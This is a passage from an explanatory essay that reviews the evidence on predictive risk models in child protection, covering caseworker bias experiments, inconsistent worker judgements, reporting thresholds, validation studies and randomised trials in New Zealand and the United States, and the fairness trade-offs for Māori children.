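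Fluke and colleagues (2010) found that Canadian agencies with a high proportion of reports about Aboriginal children were more likely to remove children, even after controlling for family income and caseworker bias. They suggested that communities differed in the support available to Aboriginal families. Differences between offices can therefore disadvantage an ethnic group even if each office treats all its families alike, because the group may be concentrated where the threshold is lower or help is scarcer.

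### The same case with a different family

Researchers can avoid the problem of unmeasured need by using invented cases. They give practitioners a short description of a family, called a vignette, and vary one detail, such as the family's income. Any systematic difference in the answers must come from that detail, because the other facts are the same and nobody had to notice or report the family first.

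Keddell describes an Israeli experiment of this kind by Enosh and Bayer-Topilsky (2014). It had 12 versions of a case, combining three levels of risk, two levels of socioeconomic status and two ethnic groups. Practitioners never recommended removing the child at the lowest level of risk. When the risk was ambiguous, they recommended removal in 20.4% of cases with poorer families and 3.3% of cases with better-off families. When the risk was high, the figures were 87% and 26%.

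Practitioners treated the families differently even when the evidence of danger was clear. They were more likely to recommend removing the poorer child, by 61 percentage points in high-risk cases and 17 in ambiguous ones. The relative difference was larger in the ambiguous cases, as one might expect where the facts leave more room for judgement. Practitioners were six times as likely to recommend removing the poorer child in those cases, compared with just over three times at high risk.

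These recommendations were about removal, not substantiation. A practitioner might think both children equally unsafe but assume that better-off parents could pay for childcare or treatment that would let the child stay at home. The experiment is good evidence of unequal treatment, but weaker evidence that social workers would record abuse in one family and not the other.

Keddell and Hyslop (2019), in *Ethnic inequalities in child welfare*, ran a similar test with 67 practitioners in New Zealand. Half read about a Māori family and half about a Pākehā family, and the descriptions were otherwise identical. The case unfolded in stages, and after each stage the practitioners rated the risk to the children and said what they would do. They saw more risk when the family was Māori, but only in the later stages, as the case came closer to formal action.

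That timing matters because a small difference in perceived risk can decide a case close to the threshold but not one far below it. Still, the study was exploratory, and only about 33 people read each version. It supports the claim that ethnicity can influence judgement, but it is too small to show how much of the disparity for Māori comes from that influence.

*Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* describes a Spanish experiment by Arruabarrena and colleagues (2017) that found no such bias among caseworkers. Neither the family's ethnic group nor its socioeconomic status affected their judgements. Students about to become social workers, however, judged physical abuse to be more severe in poor families than in middle-income ones. Keddell suggests that experience may reduce the bias. Caseworkers may also be better at guessing what such an experiment is testing. Either way, the result is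 a reason not to assume that all caseworkers are biased.

All these experiments leave out much of what happens in a real case. Practitioners answer alone, without meeting the parents or facing the consequences of a mistake. In practice, they can visit the home and consult a supervisor, which could correct a first impression or reinforce it. Vignettes also cannot show how many real cases are close enough to the threshold for a small bias to change the result.

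Unequal decisions can still be accurate. If poverty raises the average risk of abuse, a worker who knows only a few facts may predict better by taking poverty into account, as a predictive model does. But the worker would be judging one family by what is true of others, when a substantiation is supposed to record what happened in that family.

### How far workers agree

Social workers also disagree when they assess identical cases. For *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025) gave ten vignettes to 49 child welfare workers in Norway. They had written the vignettes with three agency heads, who thought them realistic. Each worker rated the quality of care from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). Agreement between workers was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.60), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The ratings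 of some vignettes were so spread out that they looked almost random.

About a quarter of the disagreement came from workers who were consistently stricter or more lenient than their colleagues. The rest varied from case to case, so one worker might be stricter than another about a parent's drinking and more lenient about an untidy home. Six months later, 44 workers rated specific concerns, such as violence or substance abuse. When the researchers averaged these ratings, agreement rose to 0.54, but the increase could have been due to chance.

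Personal values may partly explain why some workers are consistently strict. Davidson-Arad and Benbenishty (2014), whom Keddell cites, divided social workers into those broadly for and against removing children from their parents. Given the same vignette, the two groups differed on whether to substantiate it, whether to remove the child and for how long. In a Spanish study that Nordmo and colleagues describe, professionals all read the same case, and 62% wanted to keep the family together while 38% wanted to separate it.

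Disagreement of this kind makes the records unfair to poor or Māori families only if it follows a pattern, for instance if stricter workers are concentrated in certain offices or workers are stricter with certain families. The Norwegian study did not test either possibility. According to the study, teams make the major decisions in Norway after reviewing the whole file, so the final decisions may be more consistent than these individual ratings.

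### The thresholds of those who report

The people who report families also differ in their thresholds. In research published in 2024, workers at New Zealand non-governmental organisations (NGOs) described their thresholds in interviews and focus groups and discussed a vignette. They usually got to know a family's situation over time while they tried to reduce the dangers. They reported as a last resort, often after a "tipping point" when the risks began to outweigh the family's supports. A report from an NGO may therefore come after months of help that didn't work.

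These workers also said Oranga Tamariki had become less willing to accept reports. They blamed its workload, changes in policy and in definitions of abuse, and an "add value" principle, which they thought the agency applied too broadly. Community organisations had not received more resources to deal with the families the agency turned away. This is the reporters' account, and the agency might say it was sparing families an unnecessary investigation. In either case, a fall in accepted reports would not mean that fewer children were at risk.

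Part of the conflict may come from differences in how NGO and statutory practitioners see risk. Keddell and Hyslop (2018), in *Role type, risk perceptions and judgements in child welfare*, compared the two groups' responses to one vignette that unfolded in stages. Statutory workers generally saw less current risk and expected less future harm, possibly because they are more used to severe cases. Practitioners disagreed most when the information was vague and the concerns were mild, as is often true when a report first arrives.

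The University of Otago said in its announcement of that research that some families became "hot potatoes", too risky for an NGO but not risky enough for the statutory agency. *Mechanisms of Inequity* adds that intake staff have to decide quickly, with little information or knowledge of the family. So an NGO worker who has known the parents for months may have to persuade someone who has only a short report and an old file.

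For *Understanding police 'reports of concern' in child protection* (2026), Keddell, Colhoun and colleagues interviewed police staff, ran focus groups and observed teams deciding whether to report concerns about a child. The staff said they tried to support families first. They were likely to report when a child had been exposed to partner violence over a long period, when they thought the parents were to blame and were not engaging with services, or when they feared being blamed for not reporting.

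Only the first of these reasons directly concerns the child's exposure to harm. A parent's refusal of services may be a sign of danger, but it may also reflect distrust or a lack of suitable help. Fear of blame depends on the officer and the organisation, and could rise after a publicised death even if families had not changed.

Police thresholds also varied with a person's role and experience, their interpretation of the reporting policy, and what the policy emphasised at the time. Two reports of concern in the same database may therefore represent quite different levels of worry. The study cannot show how often this happens, because it examined how people reasoned and did not count their decisions.

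The agency's response affects what the police report next. Keddell and colleagues found that the agency's resistance to accepting reports varied by location and could increase reporting over time. An officer who still thinks a child is in danger after a report is refused has a reason to report again, though refusals may discourage some reporters.

Repeated reports of this kind could raise a family's risk score. The ministry's model counted the months in the previous year when the police had notified the agency about violence involving other children in the family. Two or more such months gave a much higher predicted risk than one. If the agency refuses a report and the police respond by reporting later incidents more readily, the next baby in the family could get a higher score even though the violence at home is no worse.

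## What tests of the models show

Both New Zealand teams tested their models by measuring the positive predictive value, which is the share of high-scoring children who later had a substantiation. Keddell reports a value of 48% for the top tenth of scores in the first model and 37% for the top fifth. In the second model, 31.6% of children in the top twentieth and 25.5% of those in the top tenth had a substantiation by age five.

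Keddell describes this as a drop in accuracy, but the first model scored only children in the benefit system, where substantiated abuse was more common. A high positive predictive value is easier to reach when the outcome is common. According to the University of Auckland team's report on the first model, 5.4% of all New Zealand children had a finding of substantiated abuse by age five. Children in the second model's top tenth were therefore nearly five times as likely as the average child to have such a finding.

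But three in four of those children had no finding. Some of them may have suffered abuse that nobody reported, so they may not all have been false alarms. Some of the successful predictions may also have resulted partly from an alert on the agency's computer or a low threshold at the local office. The positive predictive value measures only how well scores agree with later records, so it cannot reveal errors in those records.

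Officials in Illinois dropped a tool from the company Eckerd Connect that estimated a child's risk of death or serious injury within two years. According to *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, it put 4,000 children at a risk of 90% or more but missed children who did suffer serious harm. One proposed remedy was to stop deleting records of unsubstantiated cases, because the software needed them to distinguish those cases from substantiated ones. But some states delete these records so that an unfounded allegation won't count against a family later. Keddell uses the case to show that improving a model's data can weaken protections for parents.

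### Checking scores against deaths and injuries

The developers' best reply is to check the scores against harm recorded outside the child protection system. In *Injury and mortality among children identified as at high risk of maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein (2018) fitted a model to New Zealand children born in 2010 to predict substantiation by age two, then used it to score children born in 2011. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2018), which published the study, said the team followed 60,006 infants and that the model could identify those most likely to die or go to hospital by age three. Death rates after the first four weeks of life were 4.8 times as high among children in the top tenth of scores as among other children. For the top fifth, the ratio was 4.2.

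In a similar study, *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues compared hospital records with the risk scores of children reported to the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners have had a predictive tool since 2016. The rate of abuse-related injuries was 2.0 per 1,000 among high-risk children and 0.2 per 1,000 among low-risk children, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*. The scores were not linked to cancer, which suggests that high scores did not simply reflect poor health. But childhood cancer is so rare that a weak link would be hard to detect.

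These studies are good evidence that the scores reflect more than surveillance. A death is registered whether or not a social worker knows the family. But poverty also raises the risk of death from illness and accidents, so a score based partly on years on a benefit would predict some deaths even if it contained no information about abuse. The tenfold gap in abuse-related injuries is harder to explain this way, though doctors have to decide whether an injury looks like abuse and may suspect poor parents more readily.

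The studies also don't show whether the scores exaggerate differences between groups. In the invented example, one group's risk is twice the other's, but the files show it as three times. Hospital records would confirm which group is at greater risk, but the model would still overstate the gap. A better test would compare Māori and other children with the same score. If the Māori children suffered less harm, the model would be overstating their risk. Injuries and deaths are also a poor measure of emotional abuse, which made up a large share of the findings the New Zealand models predicted.

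Keddell sees some promise in hospital data. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* suggests that a model trained to predict injuries would avoid the subjective decision to substantiate maltreatment and reduce some effects of surveillance, although misleading correlations could remain. But serious injuries are rare, which is why the ministry had rejected predicting a similar outcome.

Allegheny County also changed what its tool predicts. The first version predicted both removal from home and another report to the agency. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explains that later versions stopped predicting further reports because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. Keddell makes a similar complaint about notifications. The later versions still predict removal, which is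 a more serious event but is also an official decision.

### Early comparisons with human judgement

A flawed model might still predict harm better than social workers do without it. Rea and Erasmus (2017) tested this at the New Zealand agency's intake centre. In the figures Keddell quotes, social workers estimated future harm with 60% accuracy and the tool with 66%. Overall accuracy counts missed cases and false alarms equally, so these figures don't show which kind of mistake the tool reduced.

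Most practitioners surveyed in that trial were open to using the tool, but a significant minority thought it labelled families and gave too little weight to things that protect children. They also pointed out that some information in the agency's database was unverified. Bartelink and colleagues (2015), whose review Keddell cites, found that statistical tools improved accuracy by around 10% on average, but people did better in a few studies, especially where decisions were complex.

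The early evidence from Allegheny County came from comparing decisions before and after the tool arrived. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that this design is less robust than a randomised trial. The evaluators, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, counted a decision to investigate as correct if a caseworker then opened a case. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if nobody reported the child again within a set period. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* gives these results:

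| Measure | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated children whose case was opened | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Children not investigated and not reported again | 73.9% | 72.3% |
| Investigated Black children whose case was opened | 47% | 47% |
| Investigated white children whose case was opened | 39% | 46% |

Keddell objects that a possibly biased human decision is a poor test of a tool meant to correct human bias. The caseworkers didn't see the score, but they knew colleagues had thought the report worth investigating. Keddell concedes that caseworkers are in some ways good judges, because they learn far more about a family than the staff who take the call. The objection is strongest for the racial comparison. The gap closed because caseworkers opened cases for more white children, which could mean that the tool found white children in greater need or that caseworkers had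 changed their standards.

Keddell also notes that the evaluation did not appear to state what share of Black and white children the county investigated after a report. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later examined the tool's own recommendations, and the Associated Press reported that in its first years the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" neglect investigation, and that social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. The county responded that the tool had reduced racial disparities in screening decisions and that staff made the final decision, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since staff may have corrected some of the tool's disparities.

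### Randomised trials of the scores

Newer trials randomize whether workers can see the scores, which makes the scores' effect much easier to measure. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. For the others, they saw no score, even if somebody reported the family again.

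Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries and avoidable emergency visits, from statewide records. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046), and injury admissions were 21% lower (p = 0.068). If the scores had no effect, a difference in the index at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one trial and is close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance, so the trial needs repeating.

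The scores seem to have helped without workers following them mechanically. Teams with access did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the current allegation and what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimated that if the algorithm had decided alone, outcomes would probably have been worse, and investigations would have fallen more disproportionately on Hispanic and low-income children. This supports Keddell's concern about the model, but the results also suggest that a skewed model can be useful to people who know what it leaves out.

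The evidence on race is weaker. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. This gap almost disappeared when teams had access. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. Differences in harm between ethnic and income groups also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result because of a software error.

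The trial also supports Keddell's view that reports are an unreliable measure of abuse. Although the hospital results improved, the number of later reports did not fall significantly. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from education professionals rose by 7.6%, but both changes could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills concluded that reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare, partly because they depend on how much contact families have with people who make reports.

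A second trial relied more on official records. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who received a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to that group. The children had fewer later referrals, and the researchers found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities. Fewer referrals may mean less abuse, but children in foster care are also away from the parents named in the original reports. Hospital data would make this result easier to interpret.

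Both trials tested scores for families that someone had already reported, so they do not show what would happen if an agency scored every baby at birth, the use that most worried Keddell. The Colorado county was also richer than the American average and 92% white, so its results may not apply to Māori families in New Zealand.

### How workers and agencies respond

Keddell's warning that practitioners treat scores as solid knowledge has little support so far. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Only randomly selected teams could see a score. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight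 to a family's history and did not account for its present situation. They changed a decision because of a high score only twice.

These meetings took place soon after the tool arrived, so workers may come to trust it more. They may also find it hard to ignore a high score if they expect blame when a child is hurt. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for situations where a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. A social worker could be blamed for overriding a score that proved right or for following one that proved wrong.

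Results from a larger number of agencies are mixed. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, used data from 121 counties in eight states. Where agencies adopted predictive tools for investigations, confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1%. The fall was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. But interventions increased among poor children more generally, and the tools did not make another confirmed case less likely. Keddell expected both racial and class inequities to grow. Eiermann found evidence against a growth in racial inequities and some support for a growth in class inequities, although the effects varied between counties. Because confirming maltreatment is an official decision, a lower rate could mean fewer unnecessary findings or more missed abuse.

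### Error rates for Māori children

Researchers have also tried to make models fairer to Māori children by changing the mathematics. Barmomanesh's (2025) doctoral thesis at Auckland University of Technology, *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, compared several kinds of model built on linked New Zealand government data. Its tests included calibration and equalised odds. A model is calibrated if, for example, children given a 20% risk have the recorded outcome 20% of the time in every group. It meets equalised odds if it makes each kind of error at the same rate in every group.

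A model usually cannot meet both standards if the recorded outcome is more common in one group. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 children in group A have a substantiation, and 100 of 1,000 in group B do. A model flags 240 children in A and 120 in B. Half of those flagged in each group have a substantiation, so a flag is equally accurate in both. The model also finds 60% of the recorded cases in each group. But it wrongly flags 120 of the 800 children without a substantiation in A (15%) and 60 of the 900 in B (about 7%), so these children are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in A.

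Barmomanesh then added constraints to a model to reduce the differences in error rates between Māori and other children. In the thesis, Barmomanesh describes a trade-off between balancing these rates and keeping the predictions calibrated. The results also depended on the type of model and the datasets used. This kind of correction can stop a model from adding certain disparities of its own.

The example cannot resolve Keddell's main objection, though, because its percentages are all calculated as if the records were correct. If officials missed 100 abused children in group B, the two groups would have the same amount of abuse. All of B's error rates would then be wrong, and a developer who equalised the recorded rates would be relying on those wrong figures.

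### The American push for wider use

The Administration for Children and Families, the US federal agency responsible for child welfare programmes, is now promoting these tools. Its brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) argues that predictive models are more accurate and consistent than the checklists most American agencies use. It recommends the models for screening calls, supervising investigations and several other tasks, and cites trials and other studies as evidence that they could improve safety and reduce disparities.

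The brief's safety claim has reasonable support, mainly from Colorado. Its claim about disparities is stronger than the trial results support. The Colorado results for Black children come from a very small group, the Northampton trial showed only a lack of evidence that racial gaps had widened, and Eiermann found more intervention among poor children.

By August 2026, ACF had awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot predictive analytics. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists Texas, Ohio, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation among them. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, the agency said the tools could safely divert low-risk families from the system and flag urgent cases. Keddell's concern about undetected errors among families with low scores applies especially to diversion.

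In *Recognize*, a report from an advocacy centre, Brodsky (2026) describes a statewide model in use in Idaho and a countywide one in Los Angeles. Brodsky cites a county presentation to link the Los Angeles model to a 23% fall in child deaths and near-deaths. This association is much weaker evidence than the trials, because other changes in the county could have contributed to the fall.

### What Keddell recommends

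Two reviewers of the New Zealand model, Fluke and Shlonsky, shared Keddell's preference for using predictions to direct services to neighbourhoods. Fluke worried that if the ministry referred a family to a service that didn't work, the family's "failure" could then become a reason to remove the child.

Keddell expected that the agency already knew most of the families with high scores, since the main predictors were past contact with it. If so, helping these families was a bigger problem than finding them. Keddell called for intensive support for high-risk families, including parents who had grown up in care. For the wider group, Keddell called for better housing, less poverty and more mental health, addiction and domestic violence services. The Colorado trial slightly complicates this argument, because children's outcomes improved without a measurable increase in services. But that gain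 came from better choices about which reports to investigate, and families still need help after an investigation.

The 2016 article also called for research on how social workers decide whether to substantiate a case. Such research could help whether or not a model is used, because it might show which differences between offices reflect need and which reflect local habits.

Keddell (2026), in *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare*, also proposes that agencies use the tools with families' consent and involve the people affected in designing them. Keddell presents both as only partial remedies. Consent would be fairly easy to arrange for a voluntary service, where a parent could agree to a score in return for an offer of help. It would be much harder at intake, because a parent who is harming a child has a reason to refuse. Shared design could give families a say over which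 records a tool uses and what an agency may do with a score, but it could not fill in missing records of abuse.

The 2016 article acknowledges that social workers' own judgement predicts future risk no better than chance in some studies. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* adds that workers' rules of thumb can come from a skewed sample of families, much as a model's weights do, and that social work has a history of controlling people as well as caring for them. Keddell still objects that an algorithm makes these faults harder for a family to challenge. A parent can ask a social worker to explain a decision, whereas the Colorado teams saw a number with no explanation of why it was high or low.
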